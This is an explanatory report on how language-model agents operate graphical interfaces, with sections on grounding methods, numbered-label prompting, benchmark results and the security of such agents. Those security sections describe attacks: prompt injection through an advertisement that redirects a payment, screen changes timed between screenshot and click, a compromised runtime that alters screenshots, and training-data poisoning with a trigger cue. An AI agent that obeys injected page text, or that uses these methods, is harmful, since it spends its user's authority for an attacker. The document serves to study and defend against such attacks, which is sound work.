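# Grounding and security of language-model agents that operate graphical user interfaces

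## How a language-model agent operates a screen

A GUI agent is a system in which a language model reads a graphical user interface (the windows, buttons and menus a person would see) and acts on it by clicking, typing and scrolling. The user states a task in ordinary words, and the agent works in the same pages and programs the user would have opened. To carry out a described action such as "click the pay button", the agent must find the element or screen position that the description refers to, a step researchers call grounding. An element is an item on the screen that accepts an action, such as a button, link, icon or text field.

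Grounding affects security because the agent acts with its user's logins and permissions. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* that a misplaced click is still a valid action. A bank or shop often cannot tell it from a click the user made. More accurate grounding prevents some of these accidents, but its other security benefits are less clear, because accurate clicks also help an attacker who manages to give the agent instructions.

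As of late 2026, several large developers offer agents of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a September 2026 page for business customers, describes a model that works in ChatGPT Work and Codex through the applications people already use, including those without an API (an interface through which one program calls another directly). Claude gained the ability to point and click on a user's own computer in March, according to Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026). The feature is still in beta. According to Anthropic's help page *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude first tries a direct connection to a service, then a browser, and only then the screen, which is slower and more error-prone. Google offers developers a preview tool for browsers, phones and desktops, and Microsoft has one for browsers and desktops.

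### The loop

These systems share a basic cycle:

1. The application captures the screen.
2. It sends the image to the model, together with the user's task and the record of earlier actions.
3. The model returns an action, such as a click at a position or some text to type.
4. The application carries out the action.
5. The application captures the screen again and sends the new image back. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer in place of an action.

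A language model operates a screen through an intermediate program called the agent runtime. In the setup that Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes, the runtime is the developer's own application, which translates Claude's requests into mouse and keyboard input and returns the results. The runtime delivers every click and supplies every screenshot, so the model depends on it completely for its picture of the screen.

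Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, put the cycle into a formula. They had built SeeAct, an early web agent that used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. At step *t* the agent's next action is

*a*ₜ = π(*s*ₜ, *T*, {*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁})

where *s*ₜ is the observation of the page, *T* is the user's task, the braces hold the actions so far, and π is the model. The website responds to the action and produces a new observation, *s*ₜ₊₁. The formula already contains the root of a security problem. *T* comes from the user, but *s*ₜ comes from whoever made the page, and the model takes in both together.

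Current tools from Anthropic and OpenAI let a model return several actions at once instead of one per screenshot. For instance, the model can ask to click a search box, type text and press Enter, and the application runs these actions in order before taking the next screenshot. This saves time, but the model chooses the later actions without seeing how the earlier ones changed the screen. Because a single response can complete a multistep operation, Anthropic tells developers who want human confirmation of serious actions to ask for it before each action in a batch.

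For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now recommends having the model write short programs that operate the interface, with loops and conditions where the task needs them. The application still returns a screenshot after a short group of actions so that the model can check the result. The click-and-type tool remains available as an alternative.

### What the agent reads

An agent can learn what is on the screen from a screenshot, from the DOM or from the accessibility tree. Each leaves something out.

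A screenshot shows what a person would see at that moment, in any program that draws on a display. It omits anything outside the visible area, and it shows a button's label but not the code that runs when someone presses the button. GUI agents do not verify that a button's function matches its label, which Jones and colleagues count among the agents' basic weaknesses.

The DOM is the tree of elements that a browser builds from a web page's code. It holds exact text, link addresses and attributes, including those of elements that never appear on the screen. But raw page code is long and full of material irrelevant to the task, and it lacks the content of embedded images, such as a price shown only in a picture. Many desktop programs have no DOM.

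The accessibility tree is the text description of on-screen elements that an operating system or browser provides for assistive software, such as screen readers for blind users. A line of it might give the type "button", the name "Search" and a reference number, which the model can use to request a click without specifying a position. According to Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the developer documentation for Claude's browser controls, the tree often has no useful entry for canvas areas (which a page paints directly, as many drawing and map applications do), embedded video, remote-desktop windows, long lists that load only the rows in view, and frames from other sites. Advertisements commonly arrive in frames from other sites, so an agent that reads only the tree may miss an advertisement that fills a third of the screenshot.

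Screenshots became common partly because they were compact. Zheng and colleagues gave the example of a page with 423 elements, which took 186,490 tokens (the units of text or image that a model processes) as HTML and 1,445 as an image, a ratio of about 129 to 1. The ratio was lower, between 21 and 30 to 1, across the sets of web tasks in the same paper, where the average page took roughly 91,000 to 129,000 tokens as HTML and 4,200 to 4,700 as an image. In early 2024, that saving was still large enough to determine whether a page would fit comfortably into a model's input.

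The comparison was with raw HTML, however, and an accessibility tree is much shorter. Anthropic now states that reading the tree of a typical page often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot, and recommends reading it first. Playwright is a widely used program for controlling browsers, and its documentation page *Keyboard & Mouse* rates references from the tree as more reliable than coordinates for most web applications and reserves mouse positions for elements that the tree does not expose. Saving tokens is thus no longer a good argument for screenshots on ordinary web pages, but a good argument remains that they work with more kinds of program. Anthropic's tool for whole desktops works through screenshots and coordinates alone, so it can operate a browser, a spreadsheet or a twenty-year-old accounting package in the same way.

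The choice of source also affects what happens when the page changes. A reference to an element stays valid when the layout shifts. If the element has disappeared, a well-built application can return an error, and the model then reads the page again. A coordinate is still a valid screen position after the page changes, so the agent can click on a different element that has moved there without getting an error.

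### Planning and grounding

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay a supplier's March invoice. The payment page has two similar buttons side by side, "Pay invoice" and "Pay all", and an advertisement underneath. (Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude's screen control to manage financial accounts, so this is not a task for a cautious user. It does make the cost of each mistake plain.)

Planning is deciding which action to take next. Here a correct plan is "click the Pay invoice button", and grounding then has to find that button. Zheng and colleagues separated these steps by treating an executable action as a triplet (*e*, *o*, *v*), consisting of the element, the operation, and any value the operation needs. To fill in the amount on the payment page, *e* is the amount field, *o* is "type" and *v* is the sum. The model first described the action in words, and a later step converted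 the description into the triplet. Simple text processing recovered the operation and the value reasonably well, but identifying the element was harder and accounts for most of the difficulty of GUI grounding.

The output of Google's current models shows both planning and grounding. Each action includes a stated intent, such as clicking a search box to enter a destination, which records the plan. It also includes a position, produced by grounding, on a grid that runs from 0 to 1000 in each direction. The application then converts the position into pixels, so (450, 120) becomes pixel (648, 108) in a 1440 by 900 browser window. A mistake in this conversion would misplace clicks even if the model had located every element correctly. Clicks can also be misplaced when developers shrink a screenshot to save tokens, and OpenAI's *Computer use*, a developer guide from June 2026, reminds them to map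 the model's coordinates back to the original size.

A planning error and a grounding error can have the same result. Suppose an agent should pay one invoice but clicks "Pay all", which pays every outstanding invoice. The model may have planned badly and written "click Pay all", or it may have written "click Pay invoice" and the grounding step may have picked the wrong button. To separate the two, researchers use oracle grounding, an experimental condition in which a human locates the element that the model described, so that any remaining failures come from planning. For the grounding step, some researchers have tried Set-of-Mark prompting, which draws numbered labels on the screenshot so that the model can answer with a number. Zheng and colleagues found it ineffective on web pages with GPT-4V, which often matched a correct description to the wrong label.

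### Three ways the payment can go wrong

The simplest failure is clicking the wrong button, which can happen without an attack. For example, the model's own description names "Pay invoice", but the click lands on "Pay all".

A click can also miss when the model locates the button correctly in the screenshot but the screen has since changed. For example, an advertisement may load late and push the buttons down, so that the click lands on the advertisement. An attacker can cause such a change deliberately during the interval between the screenshot and the click, known as the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. An attacker who controls the runtime does not need this interval, because the runtime can alter the screenshot before the model receives it.

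In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) treat clicks that miss their target, altered screenshots and screen changes as causes of one vulnerability, in which an agent uses its authority on a different element from the one the model described. They argue that this is a security problem as well as a reliability problem, because the effect of a command such as a click at position (450, 320) depends on what is on the screen. An access rule that inspects only the command cannot tell whether the click will acknowledge an alert or reset an administrator's password.

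In the remaining failure, the click lands exactly where the model intended, but the advertisement has misled the model. It contains text telling agents that payment now goes through the advertiser's own page, and the model accepts this and clicks on the advertisement. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text or images in content the agent will read so that it follows the attacker's instruction instead of the user's. Jones and colleagues note that filters that inspect only a page's text offer GUI agents little protection, since a model that interprets screenshots can read words in an image just as well. Anthropic warns that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands on a web page or in an image even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

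Misses and mismatched screens concern where the action lands, while prompt injection concerns whose instruction the agent follows. Better grounding can address a miss, but it cannot stop the agent from accurately clicking an element it should not have chosen. The distinction is not exact, because an advertisement that looks like a payment button contains no instruction but can still lead the model to choose the click the attacker wants and carry it out accurately. For judging a grounding method, that case belongs with prompt injection because the click reached the element that the model chose.

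### Attackers, and how studies count their success

Research on these failures assumes very different attackers, and a defence against one may be useless against another.

The most common attacker writes a web page, a review, an email or a shared document and waits for an agent to read it. Jones and colleagues assume a broad version of this attacker, who controls web content, linked files, interface elements and the output of external tools, but has no access to the agent platform or to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). An attacker who buys advertising space controls only a rectangle on somebody else's page and usually does not know what task brings an agent there. Advertising is still attractive because one advertisement can appear on many sites that users trust.

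An unprivileged program on the same machine, meaning an ordinary application without administrator rights, cannot rewrite the agent, but it can open windows to change what is on the screen at a chosen moment. A compromised agent runtime is far more powerful because it controls both what the model sees and where the clicks go. Liu and colleagues assume that the runtime was compromised through a malicious tool server or a tampered software component. An attacker with that control could often do the damage without using the model, but they argue that altering the screenshot makes the result look like one of the agent's ordinary mistakes. Finally, someone may poison the training data before the user installs anything, adding examples that teach the model to misbehave when a particular cue appears.

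Studies report results against these attackers as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. Some studies count each step of a task as an attempt, while others count each whole task or each click, and the resulting rates differ greatly. If steps were independent, an attack that works on 10 per cent of steps would work at least once in about 65 per cent of ten-step tasks (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real steps are not independent, because the same model processes the same page repeatedly, so this formula cannot convert one rate into the other. Studies also define the attacker's aim differently. One may count a click on a hostile advertisement as a success, while another may require that money leave the account.

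## Numbered labels drawn on the screenshot

In October 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4V could describe a photograph in detail but could rarely give the position of an object in it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, worked around this by drawing a number on each object and having the model answer with a number, which a program converted back into a position. Set-of-Mark prompting needs no training, and builders of GUI agents had adopted it by January 2024.

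### The method

A segmentation model first divides the image into regions, such as a laptop, a lamp or a chair. A program then draws a unique mark on each region and records which mark belongs to which region. The language model receives the marked image and answers the user's question with a mark, such as "9" for the laptop on the right. The program looks up 9 in its record to find the exact pixels of that laptop.

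A model F ordinarily turns an image I and a text T into an output, F(I, T). Set-of-Mark prompting changes only the image:

output = F(SoM(I), T)

Here SoM(I) is the image with the marks drawn on it. The text prompt does not have to mention the marks, and GPT-4V often used the numbers in its answers without being told to. A user can also refer to marks by number, for example by asking whether the fruit marked 3 can go into the bowl marked 2.

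The choice of mark matters because the model must be able to read the mark in the image and write it in its answer. Yang and colleagues call marks that the model can write "speakable". Earlier researchers had drawn red circles around objects. A model can see these circles, but it has no short way to name one among twenty. Numbers and letters are easy to read and write, and they take up little space. Yang and colleagues added boxes and outlines to them only to show how far each region extends.

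### Where each number goes

The simplest place for a mark is the centre of its region, but when two regions have nearly the same centre, the marks cover each other or one lands on the wrong object. Yang and colleagues' placement algorithm handles the regions in order of area, from smallest to largest. For each region, it removes any part that smaller regions already cover, then puts the mark at the point in the remaining area farthest from any boundary. It finds this point with a distance transform, which calculates each pixel's distance to the nearest edge.

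Suppose an advertisement is 360 pixels wide and 160 high, and contains an 80-pixel square button that starts 160 pixels from the advertisement's left edge and 40 pixels from its top. Measured from its top-left corner, the advertisement's centre is (180, 80), which is inside the button. A number drawn there to label the advertisement would look like the button's number.

The algorithm starts with the button because it is smaller, covering 6,400 square pixels to the advertisement's 57,600. It puts the button's mark at (200, 80), which is 40 pixels from every edge of the button. Then it cuts the button out of the advertisement. The largest space left is a 160-by-160-pixel square to the left of the button, so the algorithm puts the advertisement's mark at the center of that square, at (80, 80). If it had started with the advertisement and cut that out of the button, none of the button would have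 been left to mark.

When a region is so small that a number would hide it, the algorithm moves the number slightly to one side, and GPT-4V could still usually match the number to the region. Even a mark inside the right region can mislead the model. In one photograph the mark for a backpack sat over the upper body of the person wearing it, and GPT-4V gave the backpack's number as its answer for the person.

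### The original results

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4V before OpenAI offered it through an API, so they had to submit the marked images through the ChatGPT website. This kept the samples small, at about 100 images for most tasks. The results are now dated because they concern one model from 2023. The images were mostly photographs of everyday scenes.

The largest gain came when GPT-4V had to find the object that a phrase described, such as a laptop behind a beer bottle. Its accuracy was 25.7 per cent when it answered with coordinates and 86.4 per cent when it answered with marks. An answer counted as correct if the area shared by its box and the true box was at least half of the area they covered together. The test contained only 177 objects, so the second figure has a sampling error of about five points either way. The 60-point gain is far larger than that error, but the method's lead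 over Grounding DINO, a specialist detection model that scored 86.1 per cent on the full dataset, is well within it. The claim that the method beats specialist models at this task is therefore weak.

In a second test, the model had to match each noun phrase in a caption to a region. Accuracy rose from 84.4 to 89.2 per cent when the researchers added a box around each region to the number and coloured overlay. If this test used the whole sample of 274 phrases, the gain is about 13 phrases, so the benefit of adding boxes is much less certain than the benefit of using marks at all.

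The most useful result for GUI agents came from a test of the regions themselves. GPT-4V had to select the exact outline of a described object, and was scored from 0 to 100 on its average overlap with the correct outline. It scored 75.6 with regions from a segmentation model and 90.1 with outlines from the dataset's human annotators. The language model was the same in both conditions, so faulty or missing regions accounted for 14.5 of the 24.4 points it lost with the segmentation model. Yang and colleagues attributed most of the remaining failures to ambiguous or incorrect annotations.

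The model cannot choose an element that has no label, so the method depends heavily on its segmentation. *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2025) also points out this weakness. The share of correct choices is the share of needed elements that have a label, multiplied by the share of those for which the model picks the right one. A better language model can raise only the second share. If 90 per cent of needed elements have labels and the model picks correctly among those 94 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of its choices are right.

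### Models that could not use the marks

Two open models of the time, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, could hardly interpret the marks. Yang and colleagues did not know why GPT-4V could, but they suspected the reasons were its size and its training on labelled charts and figures.

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *List Items One by One*, found a more specific explanation. A model has to read the tags, recognise the objects and link each tag to its object. LLaVA-1.5 could do the first two but struggled with the third. Given a picture of a vase with seven tags, it listed more than seven objects and repeated itself. Its training data contained very few images that teach the link between tag and object. In one set of 595,000 images, the researchers found 12 with tags of this kind. Training on about 10,000 tagged images, each with a list describing the tagged objects in order, was enough to teach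 LLaVA-1.5 to link tags to objects reliably.

Labels can also be confused with text already in the image. Yang and colleagues warn that numeric marks will confuse the model on a page of arithmetic, and that letters may be a poor choice for a screenshot of a document. They leave users to choose suitable marks. GUI agents often face this problem. In a list of invoices, for example, a label reading "12" may appear next to an amount of 12.

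More recent models are still sensitive to how marks look. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) describes tests in which models judged which of two marked points was closer to the camera. No marker style was best for every model. Changing the size of the markers or the position of their labels generally affected accuracy more than changing their colour or shape, but switching to square markers alone still moved InternVL3, an open model, from fourth to eighth place. The effect on screenshots may differ in size, but a developer who changes models cannot assume that the old label style still works best.

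### Finding the regions of an interface

Unlike a photograph, an interface usually comes with a record of what is in it. On a web page that record is the DOM, and developers can take the regions from it instead of using a segmentation model. For *VisualWebArena*, a set of 910 web tasks, Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024) used JavaScript to draw a box and a number on every interactive element.

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used a similar tool, which selects elements by type using fixed rules and puts a number in the top-left corner of each. *WebVoyager* also gave the model a list of the elements, with each one's type and text and sometimes the description that the page provides for assistive software. All-black borders and labels gave higher success rates than a mixture of colours.

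On a desktop, the regions can come from the accessibility tree. Each operating system supplies this tree differently, so *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses different software to read it on Ubuntu and on Windows. Some agents in *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), a test environment for Windows, draw the labels using the names, types and positions of elements in the tree. Others get their regions from models that process only the pixels.

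These numbers are temporary. In *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark in which models play a bomb-defusal game, each label is unique within one screenshot but can refer to something else in the next. An agent that reuses "7" from an earlier step may press the wrong button. The same risk arises if the model returns several actions at once and the first changes the page. In preliminary experiments for *GPTNT*, models behaved most consistently when the labels followed normal reading order.

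### OmniParser

Some programs provide no DOM and no usable accessibility tree, so the agent needs a detector that finds elements from the pixels alone. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent*, built one at Microsoft from three components:

- A detection model finds buttons and icons. The researchers trained it on about 67,000 screenshots of popular web pages, with the boxes in each page's DOM as the correct answers.
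- A text reader finds written words and the boxes around them.
- A captioning model describes what each icon is for, so that a picture of a gear wheel becomes "Settings".

OmniParser merges the boxes from the first two components and drops boxes that overlap by more than 90 per cent. It then puts a number next to each remaining box, placed to cover as little of the other boxes as possible. The language model receives the labelled screenshot and a text list of what each number refers to.

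The text list greatly improves accuracy. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4V 112 tasks that each named one element in a labelled screenshot. It picked the right number in 70.5 per cent of tasks from the image alone, and in 93.8 per cent with the list's descriptions. On screens with more than 40 boxes, accuracy was lower, at 62 per cent without descriptions and 90 per cent with them.

On ScreenSpot, a benchmark of more than 600 screenshots from phones, computers and websites, OmniParser raised GPT-4V's accuracy from 16.2 to 73.0 per cent. The 73.0 per cent figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers trained the captioning model on icons from ScreenSpot's own screenshots, although the training captions did not contain the answers to the benchmark's tasks. The 112 tasks also used ScreenSpot images. A version without captions, which used Grounding DINO in place of the new detector,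 still reached 58.4 per cent, so most of the gain did not depend on the captions.

Microsoft announced a second version in February 2025. In *OmniParser V2*, Lu, Dhome-Casanova and colleagues report that it finds small elements more accurately and has 60 per cent lower latency. They tested it on ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder benchmark with high-resolution screens and tiny targets, where GPT-4o scored 39.6 with OmniParser and 0.8 without it. GPT-4o is now an old model, and models that predict click positions directly may score much higher without OmniParser. Microsoft gives the average processing time as 0.6 seconds per screenshot on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. It also lists the agent model Fara-7B among the systems that use OmniParser.

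### From a number to a click

To turn the model's answer into an action, the application needs a table that connects each label to an element. *Proactive Detection of GUI Defects in Multi-Window Scenarios via Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), which uses labels to find display faults, writes this table as

M = {(*m*ᵢ, typeᵢ, textᵢ, *b*ᵢ, clickᵢ)}

where *m*ᵢ is the label, *b*ᵢ is the element's box, and clickᵢ records whether the element is clickable. For the payment page described earlier, the table might look like this, with positions in pixels and every element clickable:

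| Label | Type | Text | Top-left corner | Width × height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text field | Amount | (560, 320) | 240 × 40 |
| 2 | Button | Pay invoice | (560, 400) | 120 × 40 |
| 3 | Button | Pay all | (700, 400) | 100 × 40 |
| 4 | Link | Advertisement | (400, 480) | 640 × 180 |

To press "Pay invoice", the model reads the number 2 on that button and outputs "click 2". The application finds row 2 and calculates the centre of the box as 560 + 120/2 = 620 across and 400 + 40/2 = 420 down. It then sends a mouse click to (620, 420). In *Spider2-V* (2024), a benchmark of data-engineering tasks, the model writes a label such as "index_343" in its click command in place of coordinates.

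On a web page, the application can also map the number back to the element's entry in the DOM instead of using coordinates, as in systems that Vardanyan (2025) describes in *Building Browser Agents*. This avoids a problem that Lu and colleagues found with clicking the centre of a box. One task was to click the word "MORE", but OmniParser's text reader had drawn a single box around a longer stretch of text. The model chose the correct box, but the click at its centre missed the word.

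Labels may make grounding errors rarer, but each error is more likely to activate the wrong element. A coordinate that is ten pixels off may still hit the right button, or may hit empty space and do nothing. If the model answers "3" instead of "2", the click lands in the middle of the wrong button, "Pay all".

The table also helps with security. Before it acts, the application knows that the click is for a button named "Pay all", so an access rule can check the name as well as the coordinates, and the application can ask the user to confirm. Vardanyan, who runs a company that sells a browser agent, likewise argues that references to elements make safety rules easier to enforce in code. But the name in the table was usually chosen by whoever wrote the page. The advertisement also gets a number in the same style as the payment buttons, which matters for attacks that place hostile elements among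 the labelled ones.

### What the labels leave out

Labels from the DOM or the accessibility tree miss content drawn on a canvas, and Vardanyan names Google Sheets, Figma and Canva as applications that consist mainly of such content. In these applications, a labelling program may find the toolbar but none of the objects in the user's document. On Android, an app can display web content in a web view, a component that hides its contents from the accessibility tree. The tree's coverage also differs between operating systems, so *OS-Omni* (2026), a multi-platform benchmark, uses it for diagnosis and comparison but not as a reliable record of the screen.

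An element can be in the tree and still have no useful description. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined a 2024 collection of Android screens that developers use to train and test agents. Only 57 per cent of the elements that needed a description had one, and only 27 per cent of input controls such as text fields, checkboxes and switches did. The true shares are somewhat higher, because some of the images counted were probably decorative. A labelling program can still number an icon that has no description, but the model must work out the icon's purpose from the picture.

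The same study found that people demonstrating tasks in this collection tended to use the better-described icons. A test built from those demonstrations may therefore overstate how well an agent handles the rest of the screen.

The tree may also list elements that the user cannot see. When a dialog box covers part of a page, the buttons underneath can remain in the tree. Vardanyan warns that an agent may click one of them if the tree does not record which layer is on top. A detector that works from pixels mostly avoids this problem because it can draw boxes only around what is visible.

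But an element's appearance is a poor guide to its function. OmniParser's text reader could not tell which words were links, and its captioning model described a three-dot menu icon as a loading indicator because it saw the icon without the page around it. A detector that sees only pixels would presumably also box a picture of a button in an advertisement. In a screenshot with seven similar switches for seven alarms, GPT-4V failed to pick the one for 7:30 even though every switch had its own number.

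Finally, a page can have more elements than there is room to label. Vardanyan describes a calendar with cells 24 pixels wide, where overlapping numbers make the screenshot unreadable. Developers have tried to manage this with instructions. The prompt in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) warns the model that labels sometimes overlap and tells it to check the number against the accessibility tree. *ProSoftArena* (2026), which tests agents on professional software, puts each label at the bottom right of its box and tells the model to make sure the number does not belong to a neighbouring element.

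## How numbered labels perform on web pages and desktops

In October 2023, Yang and colleagues showed that numbered labels helped GPT-4V find objects in photographs. Three months later, Zheng and colleagues ran one of the first large tests of labels on web pages. GPT-4V got roughly twice as many steps right when it chose elements from a written list as when it used the labels. In later tests, labels did better in some settings, mostly when the model also received the elements' text or was poor at giving coordinates.

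### The four grounding routes in SeeAct

At each step in SeeAct, GPT-4V first describes the next action in words. Zheng and colleagues compared four ways of identifying the element that the description refers to.

In the attribute route, GPT-4V also gave the element's type and exact text, such as a button with the text "Pay invoice". A program searched the DOM for a match, and if it found several, GPT-4V chose among them. This fails on elements without text, which include many icons. It also fails when the visible text belongs to a neighbouring element in the page's code. For example, the caption of a form field can be a separate element from the field itself.

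For text choices, a small ranking model cut the page down to 50 candidate elements. SeeAct presented these to GPT-4V in groups of 17 as multiple-choice questions. Each question listed the HTML text of each element in the group as an option, plus "none of these".

For the label route, SeeAct drew a box around each of the same 50 candidates and put a number at the box's bottom-left corner. GPT-4V answered with a number, or with "NA" if its target had no box. Many later label systems also list the candidates' text in the prompt, but SeeAct's prompt for this route did not.

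The fourth route was oracle grounding by a person.

### Results on saved and live pages

The first tests used saved pages from Mind2Web, a collection of more than 2,000 tasks on 137 websites. Zheng and colleagues took 30 tasks from each of its three test sets. One set has new tasks on sites from the collection's training data, one has new sites, and one has new subject areas. GPT-4V was not trained on the collection for this test, so the three sets serve mostly as separate samples. A step counted as a success only if GPT-4V chose both the right element and the right operation.

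| Grounding route | New tasks (% of steps) | New sites (% of steps) | New subject areas (% of steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element attributes | 16.1 | 12.1 | 19.0 |
| Image labels | 20.3 | 13.9 | 23.7 |
| Text choices | 39.1 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| Oracle (a person) | 61.9 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

Zheng and colleagues write in their introduction that text choices beat image labels by up to 10 per cent. Their table shows a lead of 18 to 19 percentage points on all three test sets. The samples were small, but GPT-4V's scores with text choices were similar on the full test sets, at 40.2, 32.4 and 36.8 per cent.

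Tests on saved pages underestimate agents because only the route the human demonstrator took counts as correct. The researchers therefore also ran 90 tasks on live websites, where a person watched every step and judged whether the agent had finished the task. SeeAct completed 34 of these tasks (37.8 per cent) with text choices and 46 (51.1 per cent) with oracle grounding. On the saved pages, where one wrong step fails the task, it had completed 3.3 per cent with text choices and 13.3 per cent with oracle grounding.

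With better grounding, the agent thus completed about 12 more of the 90 tasks, but 44 failed even when a person found every element. The gap between text choices and the oracle was wider on longer tasks, where an early misplaced click affects every later step. Zheng and colleagues did not report live results for labels. They also closed pop-up advertisements by hand and avoided tasks that needed a login, so the live results provide little evidence about the situations in which a wrong click would matter most.

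### How GPT-4V chose the wrong label

To find out why labels did so badly, the researchers examined 100 steps in which GPT-4V described the right action but grounded it wrongly. In 54 of them, the element it described had no label. The correct answer was "NA", but GPT-4V wrongly reported a box around the element and made up a number. In the other 46, it located the element's box but gave the number of a different one, often a neighbour's.

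The number of elements on a page helps explain the invented labels. Pages in the test sets averaged between about 490 and 610 elements, and SeeAct offered GPT-4V only 17 candidates at a time. If each group had its own image, the target was missing from at least two of the three images for every step, and "NA" was the right answer for those. GPT-4V had to notice that one small button among hundreds had no box, while similar buttons all around it did. Ranking also contributed to the failures. If the ranking model left the target out of its 50 candidates, GPT-4V could avoid a wrong click by answering "NA" but had no way to select the target.

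Text choices had the same gaps because they used the same candidates, but the gaps caused far less trouble. It is probably easier to notice that "Pay invoice" is missing from 17 written options than that a box is missing from a crowded image.

The mismatched labels come from the layout. In a list of invoices with a "Pay" button in each row, a number at the bottom-left corner of the March button sits just above the April button and may be almost as close to one as to the other. The model has to work out from relative position which button the number belongs to, and a mistake would pay the wrong supplier. Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4V was weak at this kind of judgment.

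Moving the numbers or replacing them with letters did not solve the problem. In a separate comparison of six label styles, step success ranged from 17.2 per cent with single letters at the bottom left to 24.3 per cent with numbers in the same place.

Text choices are weak when elements have identical text. One page in the tests had several "Schedule" buttons with the same HTML, and GPT-4V tended to pick the first option that seemed to fit. Numbered labels should work better here, because the buttons differ in position.

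### Labels with a text list on web pages

An agent can use labels and text together. In tests on VisualWebArena, Koh and colleagues gave the model a labelled screenshot and a list of each element's number, type and text. They compared this with a plain screenshot plus the page's accessibility tree, in which every element also has a reference number. Both versions included captions for the pictures on the page, and the model did not have to give coordinates in either.

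GPT-4V completed 15.05 per cent of the 910 tasks with the tree and 16.37 per cent with labels. That is a difference of 12 tasks, which could easily be chance. Most of it came from one of the three sites, a copy of the forum Reddit, where success rose from 12.38 to 17.14 per cent. On a site of classified advertisements it rose from 8.12 to 9.83 per cent, and on a shopping site it fell slightly, from 19.74 to 19.31. (The running text of the paper swaps the forum and classifieds figures; these follow its table.)

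Koh and colleagues attribute the gains to pages with many small, closely packed pictures. An accessibility tree may list twenty such pictures without showing which entry matches which picture on the screen, while a number drawn on each picture identifies it. In one task, the agent had to find the latest listing for a white Google Pixel phone and offer $10 less than the asking price. The agent using labels succeeded by filtering the search results for mobile phones, while the agent using the tree never found suitable search terms.

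Labels did not noticeably help the other models. Gemini-Pro dropped from 6.04 to 5.71 per cent with labels, and two open models stayed below 1 per cent with or without them. GPT-4o later reached 19.78 per cent with labels, which shows that it was a stronger model, but there was no matching run on the tree to show whether labels helped it.

### Labels on a desktop

Xie and colleagues ran a broader comparison on OSWorld, which has 369 tasks on Ubuntu. With only a screenshot, the model had to work out coordinates itself. A second version added an accessibility tree that listed each element's position, so the model could copy coordinates from the text. The label version put numbered boxes on the screenshot and added a text list of each element's number, type, name and text. Students unfamiliar with the software completed 72.36 per cent of the tasks.

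| Model | Plain screenshot (% of tasks) | Screenshot and tree (% of tasks) | Labels and text list (% of tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 5.26 | 12.17 | 11.77 |
| GPT-4o | 5.03 | 11.21 | 4.59 |
| Gemini-Pro-1.5 | 5.40 | 5.10 | 7.79 |
| Claude-3-Opus | 2.42 | 4.41 | 6.72 |
| Gemini-ProV | 5.80 | 3.48 | 1.06 |
| CogAgent | 1.11 | 1.32 | 0.99 |

Compared with plain screenshots, labels more than doubled the success rates of GPT-4V and Claude-3-Opus and also helped Gemini-Pro-1.5, but they made the other three models worse. The rates are all so low that many of the differences come to only a few tasks. GPT-4V completed one or two fewer tasks with labels than with the tree. GPT-4o completed about 24 fewer, a difference that is harder to dismiss.

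Xie and colleagues suspect that desktops have too many elements for labels to work well. A spreadsheet can fill the screen with cells, and a box around every cell adds clutter that may cancel out the benefit of labels. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. On office tasks, which include spreadsheets, GPT-4V did slightly better with labels (8.55 per cent) than with the accessibility tree (6.99 per cent).

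Their stronger objection is that some tasks require a position instead of an element. To crop a photograph, for example, an agent must drag from one point in the picture to another, but a label can identify only the whole picture.

Even with labels, the agent coped poorly with a rearranged screen. One test used 28 tasks on which GPT-4V with labels did fairly well, succeeding about half the time. When the windows were moved, shrunk or covered by irrelevant programs, the success rate fell by more than 60 per cent, and in the worst case by about 80 per cent. The agent could sometimes switch to the right window but failed to enlarge it, which is a planning failure that better labels would not fix.

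### Why labels help in some tests and not in others

The text that comes with the labels probably matters more than the numbers. SeeAct tested labels without such text, and they performed badly. OmniParser reports that GPT-4V chose the correct label much more often when it received descriptions along with the numbers.

VisualWebArena and OSWorld supplied text in every label condition, so their results cannot isolate the effect of the drawn numbers. In OSWorld, GPT-4 completed 12.24 per cent of tasks using only the accessibility tree, slightly more than GPT-4V did with a labelled screenshot. This suggests that, for that generation of models, most of the benefit credited to labels on desktops may have come from the accompanying text.

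Gaps in the accessibility tree also left some desktop elements without labels. A model that gives coordinates from a plain screenshot can still reach these elements if its coordinates are accurate enough, but in early 2024 they rarely were.

### Labels against coordinates on newer models

Newer models locate their targets on the screen much more accurately. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison, using 2,910 short web tasks, each built around a single component such as a date picker or a slider. In one task, the page has three similar small tables named Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent must filter the Invoices table for late payments in euros and then press that table's own "Apply" button.

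Six models ran in the same software under three setups, with a limit of 20 steps. The tree setup provided a screenshot and the accessibility tree, the label setup provided a screenshot with numbered elements, and the coordinate setup provided only a plain screenshot.

| Model | Tree (% of tasks) | Labels (% of tasks) | Coordinates (% of tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
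| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
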